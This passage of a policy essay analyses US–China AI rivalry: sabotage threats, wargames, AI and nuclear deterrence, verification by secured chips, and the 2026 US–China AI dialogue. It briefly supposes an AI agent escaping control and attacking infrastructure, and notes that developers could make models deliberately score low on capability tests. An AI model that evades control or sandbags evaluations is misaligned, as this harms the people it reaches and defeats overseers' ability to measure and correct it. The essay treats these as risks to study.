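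His argument works only for a middle range of speeds. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China will have no need to attack. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Chinese officials might see all the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. Predicting how an unprecedented technology will affect the balance of power is also much harder than knowing what a laboratory is doing.

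Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat can seem plausible at every step and still probably fail to restrain a rival.

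Sarah Kreps takes almost the opposite view of gradual progress in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, so faster development could improve stability. The false-alarm example partly supports her argument. If an agency has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one is 72 per cent over a year and 98 per cent over three years. But slower progress also gives officials more time to check each alarm before acting, so faster progress would be safer only if governments used that time poorly.

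### How people behave in exercises

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage, so researchers have turned to games. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how beliefs about the speed of progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they cannot yet settle the dispute over MAIM.

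Earlier RAND exercises, named Cyber Surprise, put players in a situation much like the false-alarm example. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account, describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's main national security advisers. The players learned that China had an advanced AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. The United States then began to lose access to Chinese networks, and cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications. The evidence pointed to Beijing but did not rule out a third party or an AI system that had escaped control.

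The players lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. Many still argued for aggressive action, such as sabotaging the system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Their reasoning resembles Fearon's second mechanism, since they feared a lasting shift in power more than the immediate damage.

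Another game, Intelligence Rising, has produced similar behaviour. Players usually form four teams, some of which represent governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system.

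These results probably exaggerate how readily real leaders would attack, because players risk nothing by escalating and the games' designers choose crises that force a decision. The results are still evidence that ignorance does not reliably make people cautious when they fear a permanent loss.

Making that loss smaller can also reduce the pressure to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. Suppose that, in the earlier example, such measures halved the loss from missing a real breakthrough, from 100 to 50. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a real threat were above 40 per cent, and a single alarm would no longer be enough to justify it.

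## What a weaker rival needs if it cannot be equal

A country that is behind in AI may not have to catch up to be safe from the leader. Under sufficiency, it only has to make coercion cost the leader more than it gains. Suppose the leader demands something worth G, and the weaker state could retaliate with damage D. Let s be the chance that the weaker state is able to retaliate, and w the chance that it is willing to. The leader gains nothing by pressing its demand if

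s × w × D > G

A lead in AI mainly threatens to reduce s, the chance that the weaker state could retaliate, because it may help the leader find the weaker state's missiles or block the order to launch them. The chance that the weaker state would choose to retaliate, w, depends on the demand. Suppose D, the damage from retaliation, is 1,000 and s is 50 per cent. If the leader demands a province worth 100 and w is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 200, so the demand isn't worth making. If the leader demands fishing rights worth 5, w might be only 0.1 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.5, so the demand is worth making.

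James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win, even if it is weaker. His main example is North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its wealth, yet they have rarely made it give way on anything it cares about. But North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, and a lead in AI might expose hidden missiles in a way that a lead in wealth does not.

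### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. A state that leads in AI could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons, stop the rival from launching them, or shoot them down in flight. It must be almost certain that any of these would succeed, so the weaker state only has to create doubt.

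Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks the main obstacle to one is cost. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leader's cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth, letting it build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

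His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset a weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses a spending race. He then supposes that interceptors cost $100,000, which reverses the ratio. But that would take a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

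Even a tenfold cut in costs is ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and overheads such as legal work made up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, the remaining costs, including factory labour and materials, would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

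### Submarines

To disarm a state with missile submarines, the leader must track every one at sea and destroy them all within minutes. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack fails if even one escapes. To keep the chance of missing any of six submarines to 1 per cent, the leader would need to be 99.8 per cent confident of destroying each one.

Finding submarines means searching tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes radar satellites to spot the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface, and laser satellites that can detect submarines down to 200 metres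 in clear weather. He thinks these would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

The weaker state could jam the leader's sensors, broadcast recorded submarine noise, or keep its submarines in home waters, where it can attack the leader's drones. Fearon mentions a suggestion that Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

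### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. The leader must find all of them deep inside enemy territory and track them until its weapons arrive. According to Winter-Levy, most unclassified models assume that the attacker then bombards the surrounding area with nuclear warheads.

That area grows with the square of the distance a truck could have driven. The table assumes that each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres and that the truck can drive in any direction. It ignores overlap between explosions.

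| Time between last sighting and impact | Warheads needed at 60 km/h | Warheads needed at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 11 |

AI could make this attack practical by spotting trucks in satellite images much faster than human analysts can. Radar satellites can also image the ground at night and through cloud, when launchers have traditionally moved. But the weaker state can respond cheaply by driving faster, hanging netting over roads, hiding launchers in tunnels or building decoys. If it has 100 launchers and adds 400 convincing decoys, the leader must cover five times as many targets. In a crisis, the weaker state could also attack the satellites, though this might start the war it was trying to avoid.

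If there are many launchers, the leader must be even more confident than it must be for submarines. To keep the chance of missing even one of 100 launchers to 1 per cent, it would need to be 99.99 per cent confident of destroying each one.

### Command systems

A leading state that cannot find the weapons might try to stop the launch order from reaching them. It would have to block every route long enough to destroy the weapons, because the victim could repair its networks. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American nuclear command network, while the Modern War Institute cites an estimate of more than 250. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit.

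Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. The leader would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The leader also couldn't test its malware on the real target. A simulation would be only as good as the leader's knowledge of a highly secret system, so the leader would struggle to have much confidence in the result.

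The weaker state can disconnect its command systems from other networks and send codes on paper. It can also arrange for its forces to retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing launch authority down if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

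Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect more states to adopt such measures if AI threatens their arsenals, and warn that this would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The measures can therefore preserve a state's deterrent while increasing the danger to itself and others.

### Missile defence

To stop the missiles that survive a first strike, the leading state would have to detect them, predict their paths, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, a 1980s idea that the United States abandoned because of its cost and has revived in its Golden Dome programme.

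Missile defence would make the rest of the attack easier. If the leader could reliably stop five missiles, it would need only about 98 per cent confidence of destroying each of the 100 mobile launchers, instead of 99.99 per cent. Such a defence would not help much against submarines, since one that escaped could fire far more than five warheads.

The weaker state can add missiles and decoys, or use missiles that change course in flight. It can also disturb its own missile tests to corrupt the data that the leading state's AI learns from. If these measures fail, it can deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities.

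### AI on both sides of the search

Geist argues that the weaker state can also use AI to hide. The Modern War Institute essay suggests using underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine and change their signals as the searchers adapt, or inserting fake images into a satellite feed. It predicts that any decisive lead in this contest will be short and hard to recognise at the time. A leader with better AI would presumably also be better at detecting fakes, but netting and faster trucks do not require AI.

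Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new military advantages faster than the weaker state can adapt. If it does, the weaker state's weapons may be exposed for a time. The weaker state would have some warning of new satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors, because it could watch the leader build them. It might see no sign that the leader had become better at analyzing data it already collects. Mobile launchers and command networks may therefore become vulnerable with less warning than submarines.

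Pimpale argues that the weaker state needs both warning and the money to respond. If the leader's costs fall tenfold, the weaker state may still be able to afford cheap decoys but may not be able to afford new submarines. Fearon replies that an AI system could not reliably estimate the chance that an attack would succeed when it has thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be realistically tested. A leader that attacked would be risking its own cities on that estimate.

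The leading state might accept an attack that didn't destroy all of its rival's weapons, though. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think there is a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Many academics, like Jervis, think that difference would matter little to deterrence. The weaker state cannot be sure which view the leading state's next president will take, so a force large enough to deter one president may be too small to deter another. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government less reluctant to attack.

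### Threats that nuclear weapons do not cover

Goldstein and Salib think a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its territory, as long as its nuclear deterrent held, but would lose much of its power abroad. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, just as its arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with superior AI might therefore win more wars in third countries without attacking a nuclear power.

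The threat of retaliation can also fail to deter attacks on a nuclear power. Moscow had warned that it might answer a conventional attack on its strategic forces with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine still destroyed Russian bombers in Operation Spider's Web, as Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts. In the formula, D was enormous but w was small.

### Two strategies based on resilience

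Mazarr calls his alternative to threats of sabotage Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

1. The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about rival AI programmes and emerging dangers.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall "decisively behind".
4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt.

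Mazarr's central proposal is resilience, which is meant to do for AI what guaranteed retaliation did in the Cold War, by removing any hope of a successful first strike. The government would disperse and protect data centres, strengthen infrastructure and prepare people to work with damaged systems. It would also keep many ways to retaliate.

However, hardening a power grid reduces what an attacker gains without adding the losses that retaliation from a hidden submarine would impose. An attacker that expects to lose little if caught may keep trying even if most attempts fail.

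Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War. It includes a resilient AI industry and counters to a rival's AI-enabled forces. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The two strategies differ on how much the AI gap matters. Mazarr treats "staying even in AI progress" as part of the strategy, and says the United States must not surrender a significant lead. His plan therefore still aims partly at parity, and a state already far behind could adopt only part of it. Frelinger and Mueller put less weight on a country's place in the AI race. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, they argue that the benefits of AGI may spread slowly and that fast followers may catch up.

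The critique argues that rapidly self-improving AI could make catching up impossible, in which case enduring the transition would only postpone defeat. It also warns that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for an attack. This is a problem for both strategies, because a state that no longer fears retaliation against its data centres may feel freer to act.

### Losses that build up slowly

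A state that grows economically dependent on a rival's AI may never reach a point at which retaliation makes sense. Suppose a country's banks and hospitals come to rely on the leader's AI, and losing access would cut the country's output by 10 per cent. The leader can threaten to withdraw the service, and nobody would believe a nuclear threat in reply. If the country keeps a domestic model that can do 80 per cent of the same work, the loss falls to about 2 per cent. The domestic model can be weaker than the leader's latest one, as long as it is good enough for the work and the country keeps it ready to use.

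Winter-Levy points out that economic sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have a poor record of forcing nuclear powers to give up important interests. But the state that leads in AI might use its advantage to win many smaller concessions, each too minor for the weaker rival to risk a crisis over.

A state cannot retaliate against covert interference if it does not know who is responsible. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection covers covert sabotage and assassination as well as open attacks. Fearon worries less about conquest than about AI-assisted propaganda that makes citizens distrust one another and their government. Backups and manual controls can limit the damage from sabotage, however capable the attacker's AI is. Public trust has no equivalent backup, and a society that has lost it may also struggle to organise the resilience that Mazarr recommends.

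The capability gap matters more for hacking than for economic dependence. A hospital's AI can be adequate even if it is much worse than the leader's, but a network's defences have to withstand the leader's current attacks. Resilience reduces the damage from attacks but doesn't stop the leader from trying again.

A state that keeps falling further behind may also lose its deterrent over time. Suppose it expects 50 nuclear weapons to survive an attack today, and improvements in the leader's sensors reduce that number by 20 per cent a year. Without any response, fewer than ten would survive after eight years. To stay at 50, the state would have to restore ten each year through new weapons or better hiding. It may be able to do this for a long time, but a one-time investment would not keep its deterrent sufficient.

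Officials may also struggle to judge whether a lead will last. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the American government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI gave a country a lasting advantage. How seriously they considered risky responses depended on what they thought that advantage would be.

### How large a gap is tolerable

None of these authors gives a maximum gap in months of lag, benchmark points or compute.

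| Position | AI gap it can tolerate | Closest thing to a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | A large one, if the weaker state can adapt in time | A thousandfold gap in wealth with North Korea |
| Fearon, in Perry World House | Almost any, short of something like mass mind control | None |
| Pimpale | Less than a "large" lead | A tenfold cut in the leader's costs |
| Mazarr | Less than falling "decisively behind" | None |
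| Frelinger and Mueller | No stated limit | None |

A rough limit in months depends on how long the leader takes to turn AI into a usable weapon. Let C be that time, L the weaker state's lag in AI, and R the time it needs to field a countermeasure once its own AI is good enough to design one. The countermeasure is ready before the weapon if

L + R < C

With a lag of seven months, a countermeasure that takes three years will be ready after 43 months. That is soon enough against a satellite network that takes eight years to build. If AI let the leader build the network in two years, the weaker state would be exposed for 19 months. If the weaker state could rely on netting or decoys that needed no advanced AI, the lag would not matter, and it could start as soon as it noticed the threat.

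Cyber attacks leave the weaker state much less time. If the leader can use a new model within a week and the weaker state needs a month to repair its systems after its own AI catches up, the same seven-month lag leaves it exposed for nearly eight months. A weaker nuclear power therefore has to isolate its command systems and set up other ways to send a launch order before the leader can break in, rather than wait for its own AI to catch up.

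## Agreements and technical guarantees to preserve a balance

A weaker state needs time to prepare its defences before the leader can use a new AI capability against it. An agreement could give it that time by limiting the leader's progress or by showing each side more of what the other is doing. Both kinds of agreement require checking what happens inside foreign data centres, and that checking can make a state easier to attack.

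### The limits of inspection

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (*American Political Science Review*, 2020) that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government plan an attack. If catching cheating takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

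Suppose a limit on AI is worth 20 to each state, and a state gains nothing by cheating once inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Counting chips gives inspectors a 40 per cent chance and exposes secrets worth 5. If they also read training records, the chance rises to 70 per cent, but the exposed secrets are worth 30. Counting chips alone would therefore not deter cheating, and adding the records would expose secrets worth more than the limit. An agreement would be possible if inspectors could check the records while exposing secrets worth only 10.

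| Item | What inspectors would check | What a rival could do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | Aim missiles or sabotage at power and cooling |
| Chips | Number, type and serial numbers | Work out total capacity and cut off suppliers |
| Training runs | Operations used and purpose | Copy the training methods |
| Model weights | What the finished model can do | Run the model or look for its weaknesses |

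Data centres are easier to inspect than chips or model weights, because satellites can already see the large ones. A chip count would be awkward for China, since it could reveal which restricted American chips Chinese companies had obtained. Model weights are the hardest to inspect, because an inspector who copies them has the model, whereas arms inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without acquiring the missile.

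Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in the Perry World House collection. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected that monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware, so that inspectors would need to see less. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. The scheme would fail if an army could secretly run an unmarked civilian model.

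Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that openness about AI may calm a rival but also help it attack. Dispersing and hardening data centres could therefore make inspection easier to accept, because knowing their locations would help an attacker less.

### What a secured chip could report or block

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the chips do much of the inspecting, using a mechanism called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

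1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip.
3. It signs a statement about the chip's work with a secret digital key, so that outsiders can tell that the statement is genuine.
4. Many devices combine their statements into one, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations.
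5. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Running for 100 days, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Under a cap of 10²⁶, a rival would learn only that the run was below the cap, not the exact total or the training method. The chips could also confirm their approximate locations, or that no model above the cap had ever been trained on them.

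The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It could stop a large training run that lacked a valid licence, or encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could run it. The chip's owner, or a group of governments acting jointly, could set the rules. If the processor went three months without installing an update, it might have to block the AI chip from working. Regular updates would let governments tighten a compute cap as training methods improved, but whoever controlled the updates might be able to switch off a rival's chips.

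Under a more ambitious rule, a model would be tested during training, and the run would stop if its score passed a limit. This would control capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy. However, developers could deliberately make the model score low, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

Some of the parts exist, but the complete system does not.

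| Part | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Encryption and some verification on a single GPU | In commercial use |
| The same across many GPUs | Suggested by Nvidia for its next generation |
| Open-source security components | Available, but usually with little funding |
| Enclosure that can resist a hostile government | Proposal |
| Guarantee processor that rival states trust | Proposal |
| Capability tests that developers cannot cheat | Unsolved research problem |

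### Making the chips trustworthy

Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust a security chip made by the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The two states would still have to agree on an enclosure, and might do so by putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

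The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, such as one in every thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, rising to over 99 per cent for 5,000 devices. Sampling would help protect a compute cap, because breaking the cap would take many chips. It would be much less useful against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

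A government could also avoid the system by making ordinary AI chips in secret or stockpiling existing ones. Aarne and Petrie want an international register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it. The register would have to cover millions of chips in the United States alone.

### Checking compute limits in other ways

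Inspectors may be able to check training runs by sampling chips, without a sealed device on every one. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. Developers would keep a full account of each large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their records matched a declared run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted.

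Random checks can be efficient. If a secret run uses 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, inspecting 300 declared chips at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in it, whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or ten million. But random checks cannot find chips that the country never declared.

More recent work combines several methods of verification. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six that are largely independent. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were independent, the six together would catch about 95 per cent of violations. Much of this technology was still unbuilt or untested in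 2025.

### Limiting the lead or limiting its use

Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees of the balance of power from guarantees of sovereignty. A balance-of-power guarantee stops one state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep its lead but stops it from using that lead to threaten another state's independence.

Hardware could support the first kind in at least two ways. Secured chips could require several states to approve a large training run. Alternatively, the leader could put its model on secured chips that its rival controls. The rival could then use the model privately, without the leader being able to withdraw it, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would share the benefits of a lead without revealing how to build the next model, though the leader would be helping its competitor.

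A leader would probably prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which requires it to give up less. The weaker state has more reason to doubt such a guarantee, because the promise has to hold after the leader has become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. It defines restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI made this easy.

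A state can try to make a promise credible by tying its own hands, which means ensuring that it would suffer for breaking the promise. An American president could publicly promise to respect China's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But dominating China might be worth far more to an American government than its reputation, and Fearon thought a growing power could not be trusted to keep this kind of promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government is sincere today but its leaders, or their aims, later change.

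Foreclosure guarantees avoid both problems by making domination very difficult or impossible, but they are much harder to provide. Patell and Guest sketch measures that could start sooner, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models' behaviour and changing the government's internal procedures for using AI. They consider ideas such as escrow mechanisms and automatic degradation more speculative.

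The United States can demonstrate restraint more easily if China is unsure that it faces a threat. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If China would attack only when the risk was above 4 per cent, measures that halved the last chance would prevent an attack by reducing the risk to 3 per cent. The promise of restraint might also need to last only until China caught up.

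### When both states would prefer restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon worked out when two equal states would choose restraint over a race. Each state develops AI at either a baseline speed or an accelerated speed that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also pay an expected cost of catastrophe, c. Two states at the same speed have equal chances of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. A state gains by accelerating alone if

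(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The table shows one state's expected payoff with invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 0.2 for x.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both stay at baseline | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, each state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 60 instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's 2026 model, in which both states choose sabotage, starts from it. When the cost is 30, neither state gains by accelerating alone, so restraint can last. But a state that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because it gets 40 instead of 22. Verification matters most when the cost is 30, because each state then wants to hold back as long as it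 can see that the other is doing the same.

In a longer version, AGI has a chance 1 − p of arriving in each round, and the states earn something from ordinary AI until then. Let C be what each earns per round if both stay at baseline, and F what a state earns by accelerating alone. If each state has to keep the same speed until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

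For the table's first row, staying at baseline has to earn about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI each round is 10 per cent, and 8 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when both governments think AGI is close.

States that can change how fast they develop AI could also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival cheats. The threat works only if they can detect cheating. It also fails in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Neither state can be punished after that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and the reason to cooperate then disappears from every earlier round too.

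In the model, the two states are equally strong and agree about the risk. In reality, the United States is ahead, and the US and Chinese governments may disagree about how dangerous AGI is. The study also leaves out any advantage of coming second, such as learning from the leader's mistakes, which could weaken the reason to race.

### The case for denying China chips

Dodge and Hochberg think AI arms control would hurt the United States. They argue that China is behind, so it wants to slow everyone else down while speeding up itself. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, but the Chinese government would make sure its own side ignored it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and keep chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise from China.

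Dodge and Hochberg wrote the arguments about cheating and history themselves. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section on counting and capping, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors. That does not make the ideas wrong, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the policy would hold back, and the section's factual claims need checking against their original sources.

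The section also undermines its own case by treating chips as unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, since the United States cannot keep chips from China without knowing where they go. It cites Singapore's charges against three men over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will also struggle to keep them from rivals. Chips that reported their location would help with both, and Petrie and colleagues expect American export controls to be one of the main reasons for developing them.

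Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is stronger. A secured chip could block a forbidden training run without a Chinese court's help, but China could use chips it made outside the system. Denying China foreign chips gives it more reason to make its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China has ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may sell it under licence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. An American requirement for secured chips would constrain China less as that industry grew.

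By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew that Germany was cheating on the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Better chips would not solve that problem, since a device that only reports violations would still leave governments to decide whether to respond.

If denial works, the American lead grows, which might lead China to consider a preventive attack. Dodge and Hochberg offer China no reassurance, since they do not think its cooperation is necessary. They have a good case against a treaty that relies on China's word, but a weaker one against limits enforced by hardware. Since that hardware does not yet exist, their objection applies to most agreements the two governments could sign now.

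### The US–China dialogue

The measures that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 are what Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls confidence-building measures: voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They would not limit either country's AI, whereas arms control would restrict what each could build. Washington and Moscow used both approaches during the Cold War. The hotline they set up in 1963 limited no weapons, but it gave their leaders a quick way to correct a misunderstanding.

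Bessent proposed the arrangement to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at a meeting in New York. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* notes that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

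The two governments still had to decide what counted as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

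In a speech earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, by the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Such an exchange could make their measurements of AI more similar without either country handing over a model.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. This was the main result announced that month, and it extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in his reported remarks, Bessent did not define a major operation or explain how either side would check the other's compliance. A human who approves a list of targets in seconds might satisfy the wording.

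According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The article reported no major breakthrough, and neither newspaper report mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

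The Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips remotely in the same week as the talks, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and disrupted a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But the warning would work only if Beijing believed it, and Washington could also call a deliberate attack an accident. A detailed explanation would be more convincing, but it might reveal how the agent broke in and what an unreleased model could do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two governments protect such information. Secured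 chips might eventually help by confirming that the agent came from a declared test, without revealing how the model worked.
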